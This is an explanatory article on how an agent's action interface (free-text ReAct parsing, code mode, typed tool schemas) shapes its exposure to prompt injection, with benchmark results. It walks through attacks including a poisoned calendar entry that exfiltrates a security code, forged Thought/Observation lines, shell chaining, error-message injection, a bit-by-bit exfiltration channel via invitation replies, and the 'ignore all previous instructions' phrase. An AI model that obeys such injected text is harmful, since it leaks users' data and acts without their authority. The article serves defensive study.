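# How the design of an agent's action interface shapes its exposure to manipulation

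## How does text that an agent reads come to steer what it does?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. The agent's action interface, which is the set of actions the agent can take and the form in which the model must express them, determines whether that text results in a sent email, a deleted file or nothing at all. Some interfaces parse free text or run code that the model writes. Others accept only calls to named tools, sometimes with tight limits on each call, and a few set the agent's plan before it starts reading.

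The choice among these designs is partly a security question, because agents read untrusted content. This is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, such as emails, web pages, shared files and meeting invitations. If this content contains instructions, the model may follow them, and how much harm results depends largely on what the interface lets the model do.

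### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other tool-using agents work in much the same way. It is easiest to follow with a small task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use an assistant that can read and write a user's mailbox and calendar. The user types "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the turn then goes roughly like this:

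1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The model generates output. This is either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to read today's calendar.
3. The harness parses the request, runs the call on the real calendar and appends the result to the prompt.
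4. The harness feeds the longer prompt back to the model, which now produces a request to send an email containing the schedule to john.doe@company.com.
5. The harness sends the email and appends a confirmation. The model produces a closing message, and the turn ends.

The model acts only through the harness, which calls the calendar and the mail server for it, so a designer can put checks in the harness. In step 3, the output of a tool becomes part of the input for the model's next decision, and it stays in the input after that. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, and later turns include the earlier messages and tool calls until the harness compresses the history to save space.

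Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation, which appears among today's entries as "Budget review". Its description contains an instruction for the assistant to find the latest security code in the inbox and email it to an address outside the company before sending the schedule. In step 3, the harness appends this instruction along with the dentist appointment and the team lunch. When the model chooses its next action, its input contains requests from both the user and the attacker.

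### Why the model cannot simply tell them apart

The harness labels the text it sends to the model. In Codex, each message has a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it, and tool results have their own item type. The server then turns these items, labels included, into a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model has learned to respond to the labels, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

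Learned labels are a weak barrier. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The assigned role depended more on how the text sounded than on how the harness tagged it. A model can therefore give some of the user's authority to a calendar entry phrased like a user's request, even inside a clearly marked tool result.

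Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a string. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own can delete a table. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that programmers were building prompts in the same way, by joining their instructions to someone else's text, and proposed the term "prompt injection". Parameterised queries prevent the attack in databases because the programmer supplies the command and the values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

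In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks has become dangerous because a language model doesn't separate commands from data as a database does. The model only predicts the next token, so there may never be a full equivalent of the parameterised query. David C accepts that training models to prioritise instructions, or marking the data in the prompt, can make attacks harder, but neither creates a boundary that a designer can rely on.

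In Willison's examples, the attack came in the user's own input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the version that matters for agents, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants text where the application will later retrieve it. The paper showed that instructions hidden from human visitors on a web page could affect the Bing chat assistant when it read the page, and that planted text could control whether and how an application called other services. Prompt injection in this sense is text placed in untrusted content to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

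### The confused deputy

The underlying security problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the language to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too.

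One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. Barring the compiler from writing in other directories would break a feature that people used. Barring it from writing to any name in SYSX would block customers with a legitimate reason to write there. A special rule for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The problem was that the compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters". It had one permission from the customer and another from the company, but no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed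 more than two.

Security engineers call the compiler's kind of permission ambient authority. A program has it because of the identity it runs under, and can use it by naming any resource. The customer had no right to the billing file but only had to name it, because the compiler's own permission applied automatically.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already defined it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right of access. Under this scheme, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes in a capability for the debugging file. A customer who has no capability for the billing records cannot pass one in, so the compiler does not need to check the file name.

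Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. The Tymshare compiler violated the principle because it had access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. But least privilege alone would not have protected the statistics, because a customer could still have overwritten them by naming the one file the compiler needed. Least privilege reduces the authority that can be misused, but it doesn't tie each use of authority to whoever supplied it, as a capability does.

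An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's permissions is a deputy of the same kind. The calendar assistant can search the whole inbox and send mail to anyone in the user's name, while whoever wrote the "Budget review" entry can do neither. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers should assess the impact of an injection as if they had given the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

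An agent is more exposed to manipulation than the compiler in one respect. The compiler ran fixed code, and the customer could supply only a file name. An agent has no fixed code for the task, because the model works out each step from whatever is in the prompt, so an outsider's text can influence which operation happens as well as what it applies to. Capabilities therefore solve less of the problem for an agent than they did for Hardy's compiler. They can keep an agent away from resources it was never given, but if it legitimately holds the rights to read the inbox and send mail, they do not stop it from combining the two on an attacker's behalf.

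David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the assistant from completing the calendar task. The outsider who wrote the entry has no right to send mail as the user, so the assistant would lose that right as soon as it opened the calendar and could not send the schedule to the boss. I think the rule is sound only as a starting point for design.

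 Much of the work on agent interfaces tries to keep its protection without paying that price.

### What an attacker can try to influence

"Hijacking an agent" covers several different things, and an interface that blocks one of them may leave the others open.

The text an agent reads can most obviously influence which actions it chooses. For example, a user might ask an assistant to read a calendar and send an email. If the assistant also searches the inbox for a security code and emails the code to a stranger, an attacker has added actions that nobody authorised.

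An attacker can also change only the arguments of an agent's actions, the values that go into each call. The assistant sends one email, as requested, but to a different address, or with an invented meeting and a fraudulent link in the body. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate attacker goal from calling a tool that the user never asked for. Changed arguments are harder to rule out than added calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that decides on both of its calls, including John Doe's address, before it opens the calendar. The malicious entry can then no longer add a call, but it can still alter the text of the email however the attacker likes.

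If a plan contains conditions, an attacker can influence which branch the agent takes. Suppose the user had added "and if two meetings clash, cancel the later one". An outsider who wants a particular meeting cancelled can add a false entry that overlaps with it and starts earlier, with no hidden instruction. In this kind of attack, called branch steering, the attacker feeds an agent false observations so that it takes a harmful branch already in its plan. The agent takes only actions that were in the plan the user approved.

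Finally, the tool descriptions in a model's prompt can steer what the agent does. They are the model's only source of information about its tools, and outsiders write some of them. Many agents use tools from outside servers, which offer them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, and that the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not cover tools from MCP servers. Someone who controls a server could describe a tool as a required step before sending any email. Writing a calendar entry does not give an attacker this control over tool descriptions.

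### How researchers measure exposure

Almost every test of an agent's defences measures both attack success rate and benign utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no tasks.

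Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with simulated applications for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The first version has 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with every attacker goal in the same application gives 629 security cases. In one office task, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and one attacker goal in the same suite is to have the agent send a security code to the attacker's address. This pair is similar to the calendar example. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the simulated application to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent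 might also fool the judge. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Debenedetti and colleagues also report utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. In their early results, the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect limited capability rather than resistance to injection.

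Measured attack success also depends on what is counted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict count, in which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, from a relaxed one that includes failed attempts at the harmful action. Benchmarks are also limited by which attacks they include. AgentDojo contains no malicious tools, as *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out, so a good score on it is not evidence about attacks through the tool list.

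The largest gap is between fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences rewrite the prompt: spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search that kept revising the attack text succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for the user's own task, so repeating that task did nothing to discredit them. The "Budget review" entry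 uses the same framing.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and, for some attacks, full knowledge of the model. This assumption is standard in security but may overstate what an ordinary criminal would do. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the test conditions differed. AutoDojo assumes a much weaker attacker, a language model that rewrites the injection a limited number of times and is told only whether each version worked. This attacker still raised the success rate against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, from zero to 28.0% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Some defences held up, especially among those that restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

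Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user specified the action. The calendar task falls between these extremes because the user specifies the action and the recipient, but the content of the email depends on what the calendar contains.

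## What can go wrong when actions are read out of free text or code?

Early language-model agents had no separate channel for actions, so the harness searched the model's ordinary text for something to run. Some agents still work this way, and many others have a tool that accepts a shell command or a whole program. Both designs are flexible and easy to build, but they make it hard for the harness to identify which words are an action, and harder still to check whether the action is acceptable.

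### The ReAct format

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that many later agents copied. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a thought, then an action, and the harness returns the action's result, called an observation.

At step t, an agent chooses an action based on its context c_t, the sequence of its earlier observations and actions. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where A contains the actions that affect the outside world and L contains all possible text. A thought, which is a member of L, joins the context as tool results do and so influences every later choice, although it changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation.

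In the question-answering tests, the action set A contained only three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. An attacker who had edited a page the agent read could have sent it to a different page or caused a wrong answer, but not much else. Developers later used the same format with tools for email, payments and door locks.

The later version has four labelled fields. "Thought" holds the model's reasoning, "Action" names one tool, "Action Input" holds the arguments, and "Observation" holds the result. The arguments are usually in JSON, a text notation for named values. In the calendar task, the model writes a thought about needing today's schedule, then an Action line that names the calendar tool and an Action Input line with the date. A typical harness then does the following:

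1. It stops the model from generating further, so that the model cannot invent an observation.
2. It finds the Action label and checks that the name after it belongs to an available tool.
3. It parses the Action Input and runs the tool with those arguments.
4. It pastes the result after an Observation label and sends the longer transcript back to the model.

When the harness finds a "Final Answer" label instead of an action, it shows the text to the user and ends the loop.

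### When quoted text becomes an action

These labels are plain text, so anyone can type them. Suppose the description of the "Budget review" entry contains an Action line naming the email tool, followed by an Action Input line with an outsider's address. The user asks only what the entry says, and the model quotes the description, as it should. If the harness acts on an Action label anywhere in the output, it will send the email.

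Here the parser has mistaken a quotation for a command, even though the model has not obeyed the attacker. SQL injection exploits the same error. Code blocks can cause it too. *MM-ToolSandBox*, a 2026 framework for testing agents, has a mode in which the model writes Python between code markers in a chat message, and the framework extracts and runs that code. If a harness of this kind ran every code block in a reply, showing the user a dangerous snippet from a web page would also run it.

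Programmers can fix this sort of bug by making the harness parse only newly generated text, accept an action only in one fixed position, and reject any output that contains two actions. The harness can also encode tool results so that a line break inside them never starts a new labelled line. Function-calling interfaces go further and give the model a separate format for calls, often marked with special tokens that the harness never produces from outside text.

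Even a correct parser doesn't protect the model, which reads the same transcript. An attacker can write false steps into a document, such as a thought that the user wants a security code forwarded and an observation that the code has been found. Enterprise Security Tech's *WithSecure Research Uncovers Vulnerabilities in LLM Agents* (2023) calls this "Thought and Observation Injection". If the model continues from the false history and writes a genuine Action line, the parser will correctly run it.

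Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Breaking ReAct Agents* that once an agent's thought named a tool, the agent became much more likely to use it and seldom reconsidered. This may make forged thoughts especially useful to an attacker. The paper's attack exploited the same tendency by inserting a harmless request, such as a simple calculation, before the malicious one.

The format of tool results seems to matter as well. In *ToolHazard* (2026), attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned structured JSON or YAML. The paper suggests that explicit syntax partly separates the injected text from its surroundings. This is plausible, but the separation depends on the model respecting the syntax, so it is no more reliable than the role labels that Ye and colleagues found models ignoring.

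Many ReAct agents now make structured tool calls instead of relying on labelled lines. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that these agents remain open to injection through their tools' results. Better parsing removes a class of software bugs, but tool results still influence the agent's next action.

### What InjecAgent measured

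One early benchmark seems to show that moving away from free text makes a large difference. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 test cases. In one of them, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the text of a review is an instruction to do something else. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 steal data in two steps, with the agent first fetching the data and then sending it to the attacker.

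The benchmark starts each test partway through the task. It gives the model a history in which the user's tool has already returned the poisoned reply, then checks which tool the model calls next. For data theft, GPT-4 simulates the result of the first malicious call so that the test can continue to the second. An "enhanced" version of each case prefixes the attacker's text with a phrase telling the model to ignore all previous instructions.

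With a ReAct prompt, GPT-4 carried out the attack in 23.6% of valid outputs, and in 47.0% when the attack included the override phrase. The version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for function calling did so in 6.6% and 7.1%, respectively. These figures are historical, since the models are long out of date and the attacks used fixed wording.

The gap may also reflect differences between the models as well as the interface. The function-calling agents were trained on examples of tool calls, while the ReAct agents had to pick up their format from the prompt. The two GPT-4 agents were therefore not equally prepared for their formats, even though the paper lists the same release, gpt-4-0613, for both. The GPT-3.5 agents also used different releases, one from June 2023 and the other from November.

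The prompt is another difference. The main ReAct prompt is long, tells the agent to work autonomously, and puts tool results in the same message as the user's request. Zhan and colleagues also tried a shorter ReAct prompt, and the results for direct-harm attacks changed a great deal:

| Model | Long ReAct prompt | Short ReAct prompt | Function calling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 18.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
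| GPT-4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| Nous-Llama2-13b | 30.6% | 87.6% | not tested |

Rewording the prompt without changing the action format closed most of the gap with function calling for GPT-3.5, but most of the gap remained for GPT-4. The open model Nous-Llama2-13b became far easier to attack with the shorter prompt. Wording alone can therefore change the attack success rate by more than the difference a reader might attribute to the interface.

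Invalid outputs complicate some of the other comparisons. The headline attack success rates exclude replies that break the ReAct format, repeat the user's tool call or contain nothing of substance. This hardly affects GPT-4, because about 99% or more of its outputs were valid under either format. But for Llama2-70B, attacks succeeded in 86.9% of valid outputs and only 39.2% of all outputs, because so many of its outputs were invalid.

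The GPT-4 results suggest that some aspect of function calling helped against these fixed attacks, but they don't show which one. A better test would hold the model, its training and the rest of the prompt constant and vary only how the model expresses an action. Zhan and colleagues found only two suitable fine-tuned agents to test, and they call for more study of such agents.

### One tool that can do anything

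Coding agents usually have a tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs. The tool's schema may declare a single argument, a string called "command". The harness can then use the schema to check little more than that the argument is a string. Depending on that string, the tool can read a file, delete a directory or upload a folder to a stranger's server.

Putting code inside a structured call does not limit what the code can do. *MM-ToolSandBox* has a second mode in which the model makes a typed call to a tool named execute_code, which passes the code to the same interpreter that the free-text mode uses. The typed call does prevent the parsing errors described above, because it marks where the action begins and ends.

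The shell tool is an obvious target. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked six widely used coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. They assumed that the victim had connected a malicious outside tool and that the attacker could not call the agent's built-in tools directly. They still ran commands of their choice on every combination of agent and model they tested, by getting the model to use its shell tool.

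It is hard to write a safe list of allowed commands by choosing those that look harmless, because you can tell little from a program's name about what its options can do. The find program searches for files, but one of its options deletes them and another runs a second program on each result. The sort program can write its output over an existing file. Git, which tracks versions of code, can start any external program named in its settings. Hardy's compiler also looked harmless, and the customer did the damage with an ordinary option for choosing an output file.

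In a shell command, a semicolon or a pair of ampersands can join a second command to a permitted one, and other punctuation can run a command inside another command's arguments. If the harness checks only the first word, it will miss both. It can avoid this by splitting the request into a program name and a list of arguments, then starting the program without a shell, but it still needs rules for the arguments of each permitted program.

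Even careful rules can still let a coding agent run any code its environment allows. The agent has to edit files and run the project's tests, and because tests are programs, it can write any code into a test file and then run it. Each permission looks reasonable separately. A designer can remove either one, but the agent will then be much less useful for fixing software.

### Why developers use code anyway

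Code is a good way to combine actions. Suppose the user asks the calendar assistant to email everyone whose meeting today has moved. With JSON calls, the model reads the calendar, works out who is affected and makes a call to send each email, and every result is added to its prompt. In a design often called code mode, the harness instead provides the tools as functions in a programming language. The model writes a short script with a loop, the harness runs it, and only what the script prints goes back to the model.

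Having an agent write one program instead of making separate tool calls saves turns and tokens. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared both designs on tasks involving ten MCP servers. The agent that made separate calls often needed dozens of turns, while the code agent finished most tasks in a single execution. Quality was similar in most settings. On some tasks that used three servers, the code agent did worse because its program left out a branch, an error that an agent working one step at a time could notice and correct. *E-Bench* (2026) also found that one block of code could replace a long run of tool calls without losing accuracy.

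Only some models also succeed more often with code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 items from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools. The table shows the average and extremes from the larger comparison, and the results for all three of Rai's models.

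| Comparison | Model | Success with JSON calls | Success with code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Patel and colleagues | Mean of 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Rai | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Rai | Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% |

The average for code in the larger comparison is slightly lower because three OpenAI models lost roughly 20 to 27 points. They wrote the characters that stand for a line break instead of actual line breaks, so their longer scripts failed to run. Newer models did not have this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with code on very large batches. It completed all the batches of 100 with code but none with JSON, although with JSON it issued every required call in batches of up to 70.

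Rai's agents used 70 to 90% fewer tokens with code, though the gain for Gemma in the table is too small to be statistically significant. The results depended heavily on describing to the model what each function returns. Without those descriptions, code-mode success fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below the same models' success with JSON calls. A developer who switches to code and documents the functions badly could easily make an agent worse.

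Restricting a coding agent to running code seems to affect its cost more than its success. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool for running code. Pass rates stayed within three percentage points of those of the cheapest alternative. The change in cost ranged from a 24.6% saving for Claude Code on computation tasks to a 14.4% increase, which was not statistically significant, when the same agent repaired existing software.

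These figures all measure capability, not security. The functions in Patel and colleagues' test return their own arguments, and the main tests by Rai and by Yang and colleagues include no attacker. An agent that carries out its user's requests more reliably when it writes its actions as code may also carry out an attacker's requests more reliably.

### What code changes for an attacker

Direct evidence on security is limited. Rai ran a small pilot with one model and six tasks, in which injected instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with JSON calls and 9.3% with code, a difference within the noise. Felendler and colleagues are more pessimistic, listing 16 classes of attack on code-executing agents and describing the attack surface as "vastly expanded". They demonstrated four of these attacks, but a count of possible attacks doesn't show how often they would succeed, or whether an agent making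 JSON calls would be less vulnerable.

Code could help by keeping untrusted text away from the model. For example, a script can copy calendar entries straight into an email without the model reading them, so instructions hidden in an entry can't influence the model. Some designs use this as a defence by requiring the agent to write the whole program before it reads any untrusted content. Ordinary code mode doesn't guarantee this protection, because the model can print an entry, read it and write another script.

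Code also creates a new way for data to become commands. A generated script might build a database query or a shell command by pasting in a tool's reply. An attacker who controls the reply can then add a command, as in SQL injection. This can work even if the model follows no hidden instructions, because it only takes a carelessly written program. Parameterised queries prevent this, but either the model has to use them every time or the harness has to offer only functions that enforce their use.

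Error messages can also carry malicious instructions. When a script fails, the harness usually returns the error to the model and asks for a corrected version. In one demonstration by Felendler and colleagues, a malicious database tool raised an error containing an instruction to create an administrator account with full access. The agent included the error text in its context when it rewrote the program, and the attacker gained extra privileges. Agents that make JSON calls read error messages too, but when an agent writes code, each retry is a new program that can contain many actions, and the harness may run it without anyone's approval.

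### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can run without full access to the computer. *MM-ToolSandBox* uses common protections. It rejects forbidden imports and unsafe operations before running the code. While the code runs, it restricts file access, intercepts dangerous system calls, and limits memory use, running time and the amount of output.

When an agent runs code that an attacker may have influenced, these controls can keep the script from reading the user's private keys, damaging the operating system or running forever. If the sandbox also blocks network access, the script cannot upload files by itself. The checks made before execution are the weakest part, because they also rely on a list of forbidden things. Felendler and colleagues note that an attacker can encode a malicious payload so that it takes its real form only when the program runs. Limits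 enforced by the operating system don't depend on recognising bad code in advance.

But a useful agent needs some way to affect things outside its sandbox. The calendar assistant's script must be able to call the function that sends email, which runs outside the sandbox with the user's own permissions. A hijacked script can pass that function the security code and a stranger's address without breaking any rule about files, memory or the network. A coding agent's edits leave the sandbox as part of the finished project, and a developer may later run them on an unprotected machine.

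A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from returning wrong results. In another demonstration by Felendler and colleagues, the user asked which people had access to door C. Instructions planted in a file description led the agent to reverse the condition in its database query, so it listed people with access to other doors. The query was valid and within the agent's permissions. It triggered none of the protections around the running code, and the agent reported success.

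Further checks are therefore most useful where a script calls a function outside the sandbox. Each call has a name and arguments, much like a JSON call, and the harness can refuse it. If the only available email function sends to the user's boss, a hijacked script can change the message but not the recipient.

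## How much do typed tool schemas protect?

Most tools take several arguments, and a designer describes them to the model in a tool schema, a machine-readable declaration of a tool's name, its arguments and their types. A schema for the calendar assistant's email tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "strict": true,
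  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "priority": {"type": "string", "enum": ["low", "normal", "high"]},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "priority", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A string can hold any text, while an enum is a fixed list of permitted values. The last two lines of the declaration require all three arguments and forbid any others. The "strict" setting is a request for the model's provider to enforce all these constraints.

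### How a schema becomes a call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual arrangement. The application sends its tool schemas with the prompt, and the server inserts them into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training. The model can then call a tool by giving the tool's name and JSON arguments in a separate field of the response.

Without further enforcement, the model can still write a call that breaks the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers and receives the word "two". The harness can catch such errors by parsing the finished call and validating it against the schema. If the call fails, the harness either refuses it or asks the model to try again.

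Constrained decoding prevents the error while the model is still writing. A model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one, over and over. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the server intervenes:

1. It converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text that fits the schema.
2. After each token, it works out from the grammar which tokens could come next.
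3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the model draws from the rest.

Once the model has written the name of the "priority" argument and an opening quotation mark, for example, it can only continue with the beginning of "low", "normal" or "high". If V is the set of valid next tokens, each token t in V gets the new probability

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in V.

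After the server removes the invalid tokens, it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again, which leaves their ratios unchanged. If an injected instruction has made "high" nine times as likely as "low", and the schema allows both, "high" is still nine times as likely afterwards. Constrained decoding therefore does not reduce an attacker's influence on the choice between valid answers.

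Constraining a model's output to a schema works very well for getting well-formed output. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, training alone got a new model to match complicated schemas 93% of the time, and adding the constraint raised that to 100%. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists some gaps for Anthropic's own models. The output may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens, and an enum value may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's strict mode also cannot enforce a numerical range or the length of a string. A refund tool can require the amount to be a number, but the harness has to check that the number is below the refund limit.

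Strict mode doesn't cover every tool. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request, and doesn't allow strict mode for its computer-use and browser toolsets. OpenAI also offers "custom tools", which take an arbitrary string unless the developer supplies a grammar for it. OpenAI's example is a tool that runs Python code, which has all the same problems as the shell tool.

### What the schema rules out

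If every tool is strict, an attacker cannot make the agent call an undeclared tool or add an undeclared argument. Suppose the mail program behind send_email also accepts a "bcc" field for hidden recipients, and the harness passes on any arguments it receives. With a looser schema, a hijacked model could use that field to copy an outsider into every message. The schema above prevents the model from writing the field at all.

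But the "Budget review" attack still works, because it uses only declared tools. The schema doesn't record what the user asked for, so a call that serves the attacker looks the same as one that serves the user. The "to" argument accepts any string. Anthropic's strict mode can require the format of an email address, which would reject "my friend Bob" but accept the attacker's address. The "body" argument can contain anything.

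Typed schemas are similarly limited against ordinary mistakes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared free and constrained output on BFCL v4, the function-calling benchmark that Patel and colleagues also used. The tested Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint did not change the share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

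Forcing the output into a schema can make a model less useful. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted small models to a list of valid tool names. On one benchmark, this removed formatting errors and raised Qwen2.5-7B's success at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. But on another, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the restriction made the model more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable. Designers can include an option to do nothing, which I think also matters for security because a model that detects something suspicious needs a valid way to decline.

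Structured-output modes can also fail on very large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on extracting data from long documents and found that the providers' structured-output modes lowered the share of valid results from 51% to 37%. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema language and rejects some schemas. However, one schema in the test had 369 fields, while most tools need only a few.

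### Where the comparison with SQL holds

Parameterised queries are the best example of what separating commands from values can achieve. Suppose an application looks up contacts by a name that a visitor types in. If the program pastes the name into the command, a visitor can type

`x'; DROP TABLE contacts; --`

The quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes a command to delete the table. A parameterised query has a gap where the value belongs:

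`SELECT email FROM contacts WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it processes the name, then searches for a contact called `x'; DROP TABLE contacts; --` and finds none. If the gap accepts only whole numbers, the visitor cannot submit this text at all.

A typed tool call offers the same protection for the model's output. If the body of an email contains an Action line from a ReAct transcript, the harness sends the line as part of the email instead of running it.

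There is no equivalent for what enters the model, because the model chooses the tool after it has read the calendar entry. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The developer could require the answer to be true or false, but the hijacked model would answer "true", which is valid.

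The comparison also fails when another language model reads the value later. A database can store an attacker's sentence for years without executing it. But if the calendar assistant copies the sentence into an email to John Doe, and John has an assistant that reads his mail, that assistant may follow the sentence as an instruction, even though the mail server handled it only as data.

### Counting what an attacker can express

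Types do limit how much an attacker can say through a field. If a field has N possible values, a single use of it can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. The count looks like this for some common fields:

| Field | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boolean (true or false) | 2 | 1 bit |
| The "priority" enum above | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Enum of k values | k | log₂ k bits |
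| Enum of 16 values | 16 | 4 bits |
| Six-digit number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| String of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of plain English text, each carrying log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. An attacker who fully controls a boolean can choose between two outcomes, while one who controls 200 characters can write a password, a web address or new instructions for another model.

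*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this idea into a system of security labels. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from booleans (least) to enums to strings (most), so a policy can allow a boolean derived from untrusted content where it would block a string. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends enums and fixed schemas for data passed between workflow steps, because they remove free-form channels that an attacker could use to smuggle in instructions. It says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

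Small amounts of information can add up over many calls. Suppose the calendar assistant has read a six-digit security code and can accept or decline invitations, so each answer can carry one bit. An outsider sends it 20 invitations, with instructions to answer each one according to one binary digit of the code. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, which is enough for every six-digit code. The model might make a mistake converting the code to binary, but every call would fit the schema.

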